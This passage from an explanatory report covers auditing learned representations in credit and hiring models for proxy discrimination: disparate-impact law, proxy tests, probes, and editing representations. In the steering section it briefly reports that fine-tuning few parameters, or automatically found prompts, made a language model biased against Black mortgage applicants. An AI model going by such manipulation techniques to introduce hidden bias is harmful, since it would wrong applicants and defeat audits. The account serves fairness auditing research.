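Real networks are also nonlinear, typically applying a curved function to each number separately between layers. Rotating the numbers just before this step would change the result, so the axes inside a network are not entirely arbitrary, and some individual units track recognizable things. Braithwaite and colleagues mention image networks, which learn features such as edges, textures and shapes. The axes also matter to a head built from decision trees, because each branch of a tree tests one number at a time.

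The example applies better where the representation leaves the backbone. A neural-network head usually begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, even if later steps are nonlinear, so a developer could cancel a rotation by adjusting those first weights. PRAGMA's linear heads have this property, and in principle the final network in nuFormer does too. Finding a unit that clearly tracks an applicant's neighborhood doesn't solve the problem either, because the rest of the representation may still contain enough information to infer the neighborhood.

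Developers can also design a network to output named quantities. Slope, a company that lends to small businesses, wanted to know which of a borrower's payments would recur. In *CADENCE*, Wu and Huang (2026) trained a small network to estimate when the next payment in a series will arrive, how large it will be and whether it will arrive at all. They chose these outputs over what they call "an opaque embedding" so that credit analysts could interpret them. A reviewer can consider whether "probability that this payment recurs" belongs in a credit model. This probability is a specified feature, although a learned model estimates its value.

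When Slope substituted these estimates for its older ones in a test on real applications, it could approve 18.2% more applicants at the same loss rate. The older method was a conventional signal-processing technique, not a learned representation, so the test doesn't show that readable features are as accurate as unreadable ones. Reviewers also can't tell from an estimate's readable label how much it depends on who is paying, although the network's inputs include the name of the business or person on the other side of each payment.

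### What practice would a plaintiff challenge?

An auditor can test a whole representation at once, but a plaintiff suing under Title VII has to name what caused the disparity. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code requires the plaintiff to show that "each particular challenged employment practice causes a disparate impact." If the plaintiff can demonstrate that the elements of the employer's decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis," the court may analyze the whole process as one practice.

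Under a neighboring clause, an employer that demonstrates that a specific practice does not cause the disparity need not show that business necessity requires the practice. Suppose a court treated each coordinate of a hiring model as a separate practice. An employer with the rotated model could show that removing any one of the 100 blends leaves at least 97% of the gap. It might then argue that none of them causes the disparity, and never have to justify the model. A rival whose model used the original features and gave each applicant the same score as the rotated model would lose once the plaintiff pointed to the marker.

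This wording doesn't bind a lender like Nubank. But plaintiffs in housing cases must also tie a disparity to a policy, and they face a similar choice about how finely to divide a model.

Courts developed the exception in cases about decisions made by people. In *Chin v. Port Authority of New York & New Jersey* (2012), Asian American police officers challenged the way their employer chose sergeants. A commanding officer recommended candidates, a board of chiefs reviewed them, and the superintendent made the selection. The Port Authority argued that the officers should have analyzed each step separately. The federal appeals court in New York allowed them to challenge the process as a whole, because the board's recommendation was neither necessary nor sufficient for promotion and its weight was "both unclear and variable." One superintendent had promoted two candidates whom the board had not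 recommended, while others with the board's unanimous support waited a year or more. Another superintendent didn't use the board at all.

The EEOC lost a similar argument in the Maryland District Court's *EEOC v. Freeman* (2013). It had challenged an employer's use of credit histories and criminal records. The checks differed by job and covered a long list of factors, any of which could decide the outcome. The EEOC contended that testing each factor was neither feasible nor necessary. Judge Roger Titus ruled against it mainly because its expert's data were full of errors, but also because it had not identified a specific practice. He cited a 2011 appeals court decision, *Bennett v. Nucor*, which had rejected an expert's statement that a promotion procedure with distinguishable objective and subjective parts could not be separated. Titus accepted that plaintiffs need not use "the smallest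 possible unit of analysis," but he faulted the EEOC for making no effort to break the policy down.

The two decisions are compatible because the officers in *Chin* had evidence of how the steps interacted, whereas the EEOC had not tried separation before asserting that it was impractical. Neither case involved a learned model, so applying the decisions to one requires an argument about what the model's elements are.

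An employer could argue that the individual coordinates of a representation are easier to separate than any step in *Chin*. With a linear head, the weight on each coordinate is fixed and recorded, so it is neither unclear nor variable. The plaintiff can reply that this separation depends on the choice of axes, and that an expert could rewrite the same model with different axes and separate it differently. More simply, the plaintiff can reply that the statute refers to a practice the employer "uses," and nobody at the company adopted column 213 as a hiring practice. Even the Maryland District Court did not insist on the smallest unit, so an employer would have little support for demanding proof about individual coordinates.

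**Data sources.** The exception is harder to invoke for data sources, because someone chose to give the model résumés, interview videos or app activity. Developers can also test these choices. Ostroukhov and colleagues trained a version of their smallest model without customers' profile data, such as subscription plan and region, and found that including the data raised the credit-scoring AUC by 4.9%. Braithwaite and colleagues pretrained small models on different combinations of three transaction sources and found that two of the sources together predicted default better than all three. With data on group membership, the same experiments could have measured disparity. An employer that runs such tests will struggle to argue that its sources can't be separated, and a plaintiff who relies on the exception can expect the employer to cite them.

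But the results of removing a source can be hard to interpret. NuFormer accepts a limited number of tokens, so when the engineers remove one source, more transactions from the others fit in. Any change in disparity would reflect both the lost source and the added transactions. Sources can also duplicate each other. If a hiring model can infer an applicant's sex from either a résumé or a video, removing just one of them may leave the disparity almost unchanged. This is a smaller version of the problem with the 100 blends. A plaintiff who had tested the removal of each source would have good evidence that the two can't be separated for analysis.

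Rejected applicants also lack the hardware and data to run the tests. One full training run of nuFormer takes seven days on eight high-end processors and requires the bank's data. The statute doesn't specify whether an element counts as separable when only the employer can separate it. A court could reasonably expect a plaintiff to try to separate it, but only after the employer had handed over the model and data or agreed to run the tests itself.

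A backbone outputs a representation rather than a decision, so it has no selection rate or adverse impact ratio of its own. An expert could still test its contribution by attaching similar heads to several backbones and comparing the disparities. The test is cleanest when the backbone is frozen, as in one version of PRAGMA. In nuFormer, training on defaults also changes the backbone, so the boundary between backbone and head is less useful for assigning responsibility.

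**The score and its cutoff** are the most natural choice when a model rejects everyone below a certain score. The employer chose to use this rule, and it has a pass rate for each group. In the Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees serving provisionally as supervisors had to pass a written test as the first step toward keeping the job. The Court let them challenge the test by itself, even though the final promotions did not disadvantage Black candidates as a group. A model that screens applicants before any interview plays the same role as that test, and a plaintiff can challenge it without invoking the exception.

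The employer might still insist that the plaintiff examine what goes into the score, but older cases offer some help against this. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a woman rejected for a job as a prison guard in Alabama had failed only the minimum weight of 120 pounds, but she also challenged the minimum height of five feet two inches, and the Supreme Court considered the two requirements' combined effect. A model is also more uniform than many practices that plaintiffs have challenged, because it applies one formula to every applicant. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), by contrast, the policy left decisions to managers' discretion, and the Supreme Court held that an overall disparity under that policy was not enough to identify a specific practice.

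The employer's argument is stronger when a model uses named features alongside a learned representation. The employer could cite *Nucor* and argue that the plaintiff must at least separate the named inputs from the unnamed ones. Nubank's experience suggests that the plaintiff could answer that if a developer can delete most of the redundant named features without hurting the model's performance, testing those features separately will understate what the model does with the information in them. The plaintiff would need to show this for the model at issue, preferably by measuring the disparity before and after the deletion.

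**The whole hiring process.** Often a model only ranks applicants, and a recruiter decides whom to call. The process can still be challenged, because the Supreme Court held in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that disparate-impact analysis can apply to subjective or discretionary promotion systems. If some recruiters follow the ranking closely and others ignore it, the score's weight is unclear and variable, much like that of the board's recommendation in *Chin*, and there is a strong case for treating the process as one practice.

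The employer's own records could weaken a plaintiff's claim that hiring software and the people who use it can't be separated. The software can log each applicant's score, what the recruiter saw and whom the recruiter contacted. An expert could use those logs to calculate how much of the disparity was already in the ranking and how much the recruiters added. A plaintiff who challenges screening software as a whole, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, therefore has good reason to ask for the logs before making that claim.

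## Does a learned representation reveal a protected trait?

A model that never receives an applicant's race may still have enough information to infer it, but its decisions do not necessarily depend on that information. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes proxy capacity from proxy use. Proxy capacity is how well someone could recover a protected trait from one or more features. Proxy use is the extent to which a model's output depends on that recoverable information. A photograph of a face has high proxy capacity for race because software can usually predict skin color from it, but a face recognition system does not necessarily treat anyone worse as a result.

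A simple proxy is a single feature that reveals a trait, while a complex proxy is a set of features that reveal it only in combination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that began to admit girls in a particular year. Once the school has plenty of female graduates, neither attendance nor age alone reveals much about a person's sex, but everyone who attended and is above a certain age is male. A reviewer who considered "school attended" and "years since graduation" separately might approve both.

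### Testing one feature at a time

The usual measure in variable review is correlation, which tracks how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Mutual information can also pick up other patterns. It measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about a trait:

mutual information = uncertainty about the trait − average uncertainty that remains once the feature is known

Weerts and colleagues used mutual information to look for proxies for sex in a public dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The strongest candidate was each person's relationship to the head of the household, which scored 0.271. The maximum possible score was about 0.64, given the split between men and women in the data, so knowing the relationship removes roughly 43% of the uncertainty about sex. That figure is an average over everyone in the dataset. Relationship reveals sex almost perfectly for the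 45% of people who were husbands or wives, since 19,715 of the 19,716 husbands were male and 2,328 of the 2,331 wives were female.

Sharma (2026), who works at the online lender Upstart, proposes the distributional proxy test in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. The test is based on a feature's most revealing values instead of an average. An auditor divides the feature's values into regions, such as ten bands with equal numbers of applicants, and calculates a protected group's share of the applicants in each. The feature counts as a proxy if the largest share reaches a threshold T.

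The threshold has to vary with the size of the group. Let π be the group's share of all applicants, so that the odds of belonging to it are π/(1−π). Let B be the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more common a region is among group members than among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the odds within the region are

P/(1−P) = B × π/(1−π)

An auditor who requires evidence of strength B sets P equal to T and solves:

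T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

If B is 19, T is 3.8/(0.8 + 3.8), or 0.826, for a group that makes up 20% of applicants. T is 0.95 for a group that makes up half of applicants and 0.37 for a group that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would require evidence of strength 614 for the 3% group, so the test would hardly ever find a proxy for that group.

Sharma tried the test on 10,000 synthetic records, with a group share of 20% and three kinds of proxy. The table gives average results at one setting of the association's strength, the same for all three:

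| Where group members are concentrated | Largest share in any region | Correlation | AUC | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rises steadily with the feature | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.263 |
| In one range of the feature | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.126 |
| In a value that only 1% of records have | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.012 |

All three exceed the threshold of 0.826. Correlation misses the proxy confined to one range, and AUC is close to chance for both that proxy and the rare one. Mutual information responds to the proxy confined to one range, which weakens the case against averages there, but it barely responds to the rare value.

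The result depends on the size of the regions and on B, both of which Sharma leaves to the company. If each region held a single applicant, the largest share would always be 100%, so Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of each share. Sharma suggests choosing B partly by reference to features that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, which differ considerably between groups. A company could therefore set B high enough to pass the features it wants to keep.

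The law doesn't set a figure either. Direct discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate treatment, requires no intent. Weerts and colleagues conclude that European courts expect a nearly certain link between the proxy and the protected trait. In one British case, a town gave free swimming to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men could lose out under the rule, so it discriminated by sex. In the United States, disparate treatment generally requires intent or an explicit classification, so a high proxy capacity would not establish it.

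The test may also miss a region made up almost entirely of one group if group membership is imputed. Suppose the imputation method gives every true member of a group a 90% probability of belonging and everyone else 10%. A region in which 95% of applicants are members will then appear to have only 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, but this works only if the method's errors are unrelated to the feature. They are related if the feature is a ZIP code and the method used the applicant's address.

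### Adjusting a proxy instead of dropping it

Lenders typically drop a feature that they identify as a proxy, and lose whatever it added to the model's accuracy. Sharma offers an alternative called a feature adjuster. This is a second model, g, that calculates a correction for each applicant from the applicant's other features:

adjusted feature = original feature + g(other features)

The developer trains g to reduce the group's largest share in any region while keeping the corrections small. Training requires data on group membership, but the finished adjuster does not.

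In the synthetic tests, adjustment cut the largest share by 35–72%, and every feature that had counted as a proxy then passed. For proxies that were strong predictors before adjustment, the adjusted version kept 68–90% of the accuracy that the model would have lost without the feature.

Sharma also used census data from California to predict who earned more than $50,000. People in the category "some other race alone" made up 11.7% of the data but about 29% of those without a high school diploma, so education counted as a proxy. One version of the adjuster reduced that share to 16% and kept about three-quarters of what education added to accuracy. But Sharma set B at only 3, which gives a threshold of 0.28. With B at 19, the threshold would have been about 0.72, and education would have passed without adjustment.

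The adjuster also removes less information than these results suggest. The lender's model still receives the other features, so in principle it could learn to calculate the correction and subtract it to recover the original feature. A simple model may never do this, but the inputs as a whole contain exactly as much information about group membership as before. Sharma's narrower goal is to keep any single feature from concentrating that information.

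Sharma acknowledges that several features can each fall below the threshold and still reveal a group together, and relies on disparate-impact testing to limit the harm from such complex proxies. For learned features, missing these combinations is a serious gap. In the earlier example, a rotation spread a perfect marker of group membership over 100 blends. In the top tenth of any one blend, about 59% of applicants would belong to one group, far short of the 95% threshold for groups of equal size. All 100 blends would pass, although together they identify every applicant's group.

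Upstart has a commercial interest in the method. It employs Sharma, paid for the research and has patent applications pending on some of the techniques. The published tests use only synthetic and public data, so they don't show how well the method works on a lender's real inputs.

### Probing the whole representation

A probe avoids the gap by using all the numbers in a representation at once. Suppose the lender that scores bank transactions knows the sex of 10,000 past applicants. It runs their records through the frozen backbone and stores the resulting 512 numbers for each person. It then trains a small classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict sex from the numbers for 8,000 applicants, and measures how well it predicts the sex of the other 2,000.

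Only the result for the 2,000 held-out applicants is evidence of whether the representation reveals the trait. With 512 numbers per person, a linear classifier can generally fit any labels for 500 people, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training data could be high either way.

Nobody should appear in both the training data and the test data. *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) compared the representations of repeated brain scans. For one backbone and dataset, the closest match to a scan was another scan of the same person 99% of the time. If the same patients had appeared in both sets, a probe could have done well by recognizing them, without learning anything general about sex.

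An auditor also needs a baseline. If 80% of applicants are men, a classifier that always predicts "male" is 80% accurate without using the representation. AUC and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy within each group) avoid this problem because guessing scores 0.5 on both. Auditors can also run the same probe on the raw inputs, as *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does, to find out whether the backbone has made the trait easier or harder to recover.

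Chance is too low a baseline when the groups have different outcomes. Suppose 60% of one group and 80% of another repay their loans. Someone who knew only whether each person repaid could already predict group membership better than chance. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give the formula:

AUC from the outcome alone = ½ + ½ × |difference between the groups' rates|

Here, repayment alone predicts group membership with an AUC of 0.60. A representation that predicted repayment perfectly would predict group membership at least as well, so an AUC of 0.60 would not show that the backbone had encoded anything about the groups beyond repayment.

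Weerts and colleagues recommend testing capacity with the same type of model that makes the decisions. A linear probe finds only what a weighted sum can detect, which makes it a fair match for a linear head. A neural-network head can use more complicated patterns, so the auditor should add a nonlinear probe.

A linear probe and a nonlinear one can predict a protected trait equally well until linear information is erased from the representation. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested both types on chest X-rays from 15,000 patients. A linear probe and a small neural network each predicted sex from the RAD-DINO backbone's representations with an AUC of 0.998. After erasure that removes only linear information, the linear probe's AUC fell to 0.683, but the neural network's was still 0.994.

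A powerful probe can cause the opposite problem, because its success may reflect its own capacity to learn more than anything the backbone encoded. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for language models. The researcher gives each distinct word a random label and trains the same probe to predict those labels. Knowledge of language can't help, so a high score suggests that the probe is good at memorizing. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

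selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

When Hewitt and Liang tested probes that labeled words by part of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as neural network probes and more selective.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks, which is that random labels isolate the probe's own contribution. If a representation identifies the word it came from, it already contains much of what a probe needs to learn that word's random label. The paper's probe scored 74% on random labels, only 20 percentage points below its score on real ones, although other experiments in the paper suggested that the probe was highly selective.

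Control tasks need some adaptation for an audit. Randomly shuffling applicants' race labels isn't enough, because one person's random label doesn't help predict another's, so any probe should score at chance on held-out applicants. (If it doesn't, some applicants are probably in both the training and held-out sets.) A closer equivalent would be to give every ZIP code or employer a random label and check whether the probe can memorize those labels.

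Memorization is also less of a problem for an auditor than for a linguist. A probe that has memorized which ZIP codes are mostly Black can predict race for many applicants, and a lender's prediction head could memorize the same thing. The control task is mainly useful for determining whether the probe's accuracy comes from the backbone's representation or from what the probe itself memorized.

### What probes have found

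The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that models could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans, which clinicians cannot do. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), a linear probe on a frozen foundation model identified patients' sex, age and race better than three experienced radiologists did from the same 480 chest X-rays.

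Askari and Golnari tested three backbones on chest X-rays. Linear probes predicted race with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.78 and sex with AUCs of 0.89 to 1.00. They predicted race better from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model (0.76), than from a model pretrained on biomedical images and text (0.68). A developer therefore can't assume that a backbone's features don't encode protected traits just because it was built for another purpose.

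Models may recover race partly from how hospitals take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that technical settings, such as the position from which the X-ray was taken, contribute a great deal. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found similar evidence in heart ultrasound videos. Models predicted age and sex well across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well to a new institution. The researchers concluded that the models were predicting other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data. Such a model still has proxy capacity at the hospital where it was tested, but an auditor would need to repeat the probe at each new hospital.

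Bajar and colleagues tested five backbones on brain scans from two groups of 150 and 69 people. The probes' balanced accuracy in predicting sex ranged from 0.677 to 0.955. AnatCL scored lowest for sex but was the best or nearly the best backbone for matching scans from the same person, so a low score for one trait doesn't mean that a representation contains little personal information. AnatCL's low scores may also be partly due to the probe, since the researchers used only a random forest, which can struggle with information spread thinly over many numbers.

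*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested résumé representations from nine text models, using 24,000 synthetic profiles split equally between men and women. Small neural networks predicted gender from each profile's short biography and a few other details with 97–99.5% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the biographies contained names and pronouns. Accuracy was still 75–80% on versions without names, pronouns and titles.

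Studies of real job applications found similar results. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) found a significant amount of gendered information in 709,000 résumés from information technology firms. Deleting the most revealing words removed much of it, but after a point, deleting more made the screening model perform worse. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler and colleagues, 2024) studied applicants for teaching jobs. The researchers removed names, colleges, pronouns and other obvious clues from résumés and interview transcripts, turned each into 256 numbers and trained a logistic regression on them. It could still predict race and gender quite accurately for held-out applicants. The researchers had to judge each applicant's race and gender from the interview videos, so the regression was predicting how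 applicants appeared to them.

Deletion falls short partly because a representation can preserve much of a text's wording. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) recovered 50% to 70% of the original words from popular sentence representations. An applicant's previous jobs or way of speaking may therefore be recoverable after the name is deleted.

**Bank transactions.** Researchers in banking routinely predict customers' gender and age to show how good their representations are. An auditor would read a high score as a warning that the representation reveals a protected trait. *LATTE* (Fadeev, Mollaev and colleagues, 2025), from a laboratory of the Russian bank Sber, predicted gender from card transactions with an AUC of 0.900 and placed 66.5% of customers in the correct age group. *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (2026) uses the same two traits as benchmarks,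 including on a private bank's data about millions of customers.

Learning the features adds little to this accuracy, because the raw spending data already reveal gender. Fadeev and colleagues also predicted gender from conventional summaries of the same transactions, such as averages and counts by category, with an AUC of 0.877.

No public test appears to show whether representations of bank transactions reveal race, the trait that matters most in American fair lending. Outside mortgages, most lenders would have to train the probe on estimates of race based partly on addresses, so a high score might mean only that the transactions reveal where people live.

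### What a probe cannot show

A successful probe shows that a model could use its features as a proxy for a protected trait, but not that it does. If a lender's model includes a perfect marker of group membership but gives it a weight of zero, a probe would identify every applicant's group, yet changing the marker would not change anyone's score. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* describes a possible medical example. Models trained to diagnose a disease from chest X-rays encoded race about as strongly as a baseline model trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. If the diagnoses had depended heavily on race, training would probably have strengthened the encoding. The paper infers that the models used race as a shortcut only to a minor degree, if at all. This evidence is indirect, because a model can also use information that training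 did not strengthen.

A failed probe proves even less. The auditor may have had too few people with known traits, or used a linear probe on information that only a nonlinear one can find. A probe can also fail because it was tested on everyone together. Suppose one number in a lender's representation has these averages:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who repaid | 6 | 5 |
| People who defaulted | 1 | 0 |
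| Share who repaid | 60% | 80% |
| Average for the whole group | 4 | 4 |

A linear probe trained on this number does not distinguish the groups, because their overall averages are equal. However, group A averages one point higher both among people who repaid and among people who defaulted.

He and colleagues found this pattern in hospital X-rays after using erasure to hide which patients had chest tubes. Across all patients, a probe did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, but among patients with the same diagnosis, it could still detect who had a tube. An auditor who wants to rule out proxy capacity should therefore also run the probe separately on people with the same outcome, such as those who repaid.

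## Does the model's decision depend on the protected trait?

A lending model's learned representation may reveal applicants' sex even if the model's head, which turns that representation into a decision, ignores the information. To test whether the model uses a proxy for the trait, an auditor has to find where its calculation carries information about the trait, change that information, and see whether the decisions change too. Comparing approval rates isn't enough, because a model can use a proxy and still approve every group at the same rate.

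### Finding a proxy inside the calculation

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) treats a model as a program and examines the intermediate values it calculates to reach a decision. A program has proxy use if one of these values is strongly associated with the protected trait and influences the output.

In a version of one of their examples, half of a bank's applicants live in white ZIP codes and half in Black ones. Half of each group is eager for a loan. The bank's program approves the eager applicants from white ZIP codes and the reluctant ones from Black ZIP codes, who will probably turn the loan down. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, so the adverse impact ratio is 1. But the program sorts ZIP codes by race, and every applicant would have received the opposite decision if it had put their ZIP code in the other group.

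To measure influence, the auditor keeps an applicant's other information fixed and borrows the intermediate value from someone else:

influence = probability that the decision changes when the value comes from a randomly chosen applicant

Here the random applicant has a 50% chance of living in the other kind of ZIP code, and swapping in that ZIP code always reverses the decision, so the influence is 0.5.

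Under this definition, a proxy must predict the protected trait and be predictable from it. A person's full ZIP code can predict their race, but race doesn't predict the full ZIP code, so only the division into white and Black ZIP codes is a proxy. Without this condition, almost any model with many inputs would count as using a proxy, since the inputs together usually predict the trait. Showing that a probe can predict the trait from a whole representation is therefore not enough, and the auditor must find a narrower quantity inside the representation that meets both conditions.

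Datta and colleagues also proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements:

- A model that uses the trait directly has proxy use.
- Replacing the trait with a perfect prediction of it doesn't remove the proxy use.
- Adding an input that the model ignores changes nothing.
- A model whose inputs are unrelated to the trait has no proxy use.

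A program that predicts race from ZIP code and then subtracts the applicant's recorded race plainly uses race. If the developer replaces recorded race with the same prediction, the program subtracts the prediction from itself and always returns zero, so nobody could detect the proxy from its output. The researchers therefore made their definition depend on how the program is written, so two programs that always make the same decisions can get different verdicts on whether they use a proxy.

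Their software could analyze decision trees, linear models and a few other types of model. It tested one expression at a time, so it could miss many weak proxies that mattered only in combination. They expected deep networks to need new techniques.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, extended the search to combinations of inputs. If a linear model multiplies each input x by a weight β, the auditor can keep any fraction α of each term, from none to all of it:

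component = α₁β₁x₁ + α₂β₂x₂ + … + αₙβₙxₙ

A component's association is its squared correlation with the trait, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's score. The auditor sets a minimum association, and an optimization procedure searches for the most influential component that meets it.

The researchers tried this on a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 variables, none of which measured race directly. The variable most closely tied to a community's racial makeup had an association of 0.73. A combination of 58 variables had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34.

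Learned features need this kind of search because a trait may be spread over hundreds of numbers. In the earlier example of the lender with 100 rotated features, each feature has an association of only 0.01 with group membership. The search could keep only the fifty terms with larger weights, which gives a component with an association of 0.5 and an influence of 0.9. Yeom and colleagues advise against thresholds much above 0.05 for either measure, so the model would clearly fail.

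The answer still depends on the axes, however. With the original features, the search would find the marker, with an association of 1 and an influence of 0.2. In the rotated version, the search can shrink the model's terms but can't reverse their signs, so it can't isolate the marker and instead finds an equal mixture of the marker and ability to repay. An auditor of a representation needs to be able to test any combination of its numbers, whatever weights the model gives them.

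### Changing the representation and rerunning the decision

Any set of weights on the 512 numbers defines a direction, and the weighted sum gives an applicant's position along it. One way to find a direction that encodes sex is to average the representations of women and of men and subtract one average from the other. The auditor then moves everyone to the same position along that direction, changes nothing else and recalculates the scores:

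edited representation = original − (position − midpoint) × direction

The direction has length one, and the midpoint is halfway between the two groups' average positions. In the rotated example, this edit removes the marker, leaves ability to repay unchanged, and closes the one-point gap. The result is the same for the original features.

That works so neatly because the two groups in the example have the same average ability to repay. Suppose instead that the group marked +1 averages −0.5 on ability and the group marked −1 averages +0.5. The lender's score is now simply x₁, the measure of ability, with no weight on the marker. The averages differ in both ability and the marker, so the direction between them mixes the two. After the edit, the score becomes

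0.8x₁ + 0.4x₁₀₀

and the gap between the groups disappears. An auditor might conclude that the model had relied on group membership, when it had used only ability to repay. With a linear head this will always happen, because an edit that gives two groups the same average representation must also give them the same average score. Closing the gap is therefore no evidence of proxy use in that case.

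Auditors can reduce this confound by taking the direction from applications that differ only in a cue such as a name. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, derived directions for race and gender from short synthetic scenarios and edited them out of open language models that were screening real résumés. In some settings, the unedited models had favored one race over another by as much as 11 percentage points in interview rates for otherwise identical résumés. After the edit, the gaps were typically under one point and always under 2.5. Because the paired résumés had the same qualifications, this drop is much better evidence that the models used the trait than a similar drop between real groups of applicants would be.

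A second experiment tested whether the models also inferred race from less obvious clues. The researchers removed names and added membership in the alumni group of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. Editing out the race direction, which came from a separate dataset, reduced this gap too. That suggests the models' encoding of race contributed to the gap, and not just prestige or some other difference between the colleges. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they can't rule out other explanations. For instance, a direction derived from names could also carry information about class.

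An edit can also shrink a gap by damaging the model, since a damaged model may distinguish less between candidates of any kind. When the researchers set the demographic component to zero instead of the midpoint, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. Setting it to the midpoint still lowered one Gemma-3 model's score on a general knowledge test from 73.2% to 69.5%, but lowered Mistral Small's by only 0.1 points. It is somewhat reassuring that the midpoint edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8% in settings without measurable bias. An auditor could check whether the model still ranks candidates within each group as before, and repeat the edit along random directions to see if the gap shrinks as much.

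If the edit doesn't change the decisions, the auditor still can't rule out proxy use. A nonlinear head may rely on information that a linear edit leaves behind, and a direction found with one prompt may not work with another. According to Karvonen and Marks, an earlier method by Nguyen and Tan roughly halved racial bias in two small language models but generalized poorly to other prompt templates.

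Researchers can also strengthen a signal instead of removing it, which is called steering. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied Gemma-3's mortgage decisions on 1,500 pairs of synthetic applications. Each pair had the same income, credit score and loan terms, but one application had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. The model's decisions and confidence showed no racial gap, but the average difference between the paired internal representations grew from layer to layer until just before the end of the network.

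The researchers then multiplied that difference by factors of 5 to 40 and added it to individual applications. In the most sensitive layers, this reversed nearly all decisions in some tests. For example, pushing white applications toward the Black average had a strong effect, while pushing Black applications toward the white average had much less. The opposite was true of another model, Qwen2.5.

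Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditors can't rely on outputs alone. But changing a name moves the representation by about the average difference, which did not change approval rates. The experiment therefore shows how the model could behave when the signal is amplified, rather than how it treats ordinary applications. This distinction matters less if someone modifies the model after the audit. The researchers could make the model consistently biased by fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters, and an automated attacker found prompts that introduced bias against Black applicants without containing any instruction to discriminate. Auditors should therefore test the final version of a model with the prompt the lender will use.

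### Separating qualifications from names and addresses

Matched applications show whether a name changes a decision, but they can't explain a disparity among real applicants, whose qualifications may also differ. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) tried to separate these influences. It generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations, including nurses, software developers and construction laborers. It took realistic combinations of age, sex, race, state and education from census data, estimated work experience from a long-running household survey, and drew names from official records. Fixed rules turned each profile into a résumé, which AI models scored from 0 to 100 for a particular job.

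The total effect of sex is the average score if every applicant were a man minus the average if every applicant were a woman, with race and age unchanged. The researchers divide it into path-specific effects:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through names and addresses

To estimate how much sex affects the model's decision through qualifications, they give applicants the education and experience they would have had as the other sex and hold the rest constant. The estimate can depend on whether they change qualifications or names first, so they average the estimates from the two orders.

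When GPT-4o-mini scored the software developers, opposite effects almost canceled out:

| Path | Men's score minus women's |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.88 |
| Through names and addresses | −0.78 |
| Through education and experience | +1.63 |
| Total | −0.03 |

Yu and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects canceled in 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, trait and résumé format. An auditor who looked only at the total effect would find nothing in those cases. These effects are small on a 100-point scale but could change the order of closely ranked candidates.

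The direct effect is hard to interpret. These résumés don't state anyone's sex, so sex can affect the score only through something else on the page. The researchers suggest that the model infers sex from names or education levels and uses the inference. But their estimation method sorts first names into broad groups such as "male-typical," states into four regions and education into three levels. If the model responds to a difference within one of these groups, such as an associate's degree versus a bachelor's, the analysis can count that response as part of the direct effect, so the −0.88 may partly reflect qualifications.

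The method also requires the causal assumption that no unmeasured factor affects both the qualifications and the score. This is easier to defend for résumés built by fixed rules than for real ones, where an applicant's neighborhood might shape both schooling and writing style. The method also assumes that first names depend only on sex and age, and surnames only on race. In reality, first names also vary by race, so the synthetic résumés probably contain weaker racial cues than real ones. Weerts and colleagues note a more basic objection from critics of such methods, who argue that race and sex are social constructs that nobody can switch while leaving the rest of a person's life unchanged.

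Yu and colleagues classify the path through education and experience as "business necessity," but accept that it could be classified differently. Classifying it this way presumes a necessity that an employer would have to prove, as Duke Power failed to do for its diploma rule.

### Which kinds of proxy use are discrimination?

In older American usage, proxy discrimination was intentional. A bank that practiced redlining, for example, refused to serve neighborhoods because of who lived there. Training a model can produce proxy discrimination unintentionally. According to Weerts and colleagues, the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz say it occurs when a feature predicts the outcome because the protected trait does, a definition that covers both kinds.

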